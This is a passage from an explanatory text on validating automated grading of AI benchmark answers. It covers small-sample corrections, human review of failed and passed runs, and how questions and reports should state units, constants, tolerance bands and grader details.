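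The correction can be useless when only a small sample of answers is labelled. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 labelled answers for each of two conditions, the corrected difference between them could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

When a strong model leaves only a few dozen rejections, it is simpler to read them all. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the task writers examined GPT-6 Astra's failures and reviewers checked their reports. They found that the graders had wrongly failed nine of 168 runs. Because this check covered only failures, like the review of rejected answers by Ansari and colleagues, it could only raise the score. Nadgir and colleagues checked passes as well. For each failed task they asked whether the agent had given a defensible answer, and for each passed task whether it had actually reproduced the paper and calculated the right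 quantity.

### What to state in the question and the report

A question should state the unit, the precision, and any constant or convention that affects the answer. The satellite question should ask for joules to three significant figures, give GM and the Earth's radius, and set the zero of potential energy. Without that last condition, a solver could measure energy from the Earth's surface and correctly answer +3.31 × 10¹⁰ J. With the constants fixed, correct answers differ only by rounding, so a 0.5% band is wide enough. But giving the Earth's radius may remind a model to add it to the altitude, so the question no longer tests whether the model would have remembered on its own.

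Xin recommends that the report name the grader, its version, its extraction settings and its runtime (the supporting software it runs on). The runtime matters because the same parser can behave differently under another one. Readers also need the band width, any absolute floor, the number of crashes and how many answers of each kind people checked. Giving the score at half and twice the chosen width would show how much the score depends on that choice.

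It also helps to state the reason for a tolerance band's width, so that readers can judge it. *ABench-Physics* (2025) uses a 1% band and *PhysMent* (2026) a 5% band, so the same answer can pass one benchmark's rule and fail the other's. *PhysMent* attributes its 5% to rounding that builds up in computer arithmetic over several tool calls. Such rounding is far smaller than 5%, so this reason is weak unless the tools round their results much more coarsely. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, gives a better reason. It allows an error of 50 in a count of 1,374,915 cells because sound analyses can filter the data in slightly different orders.
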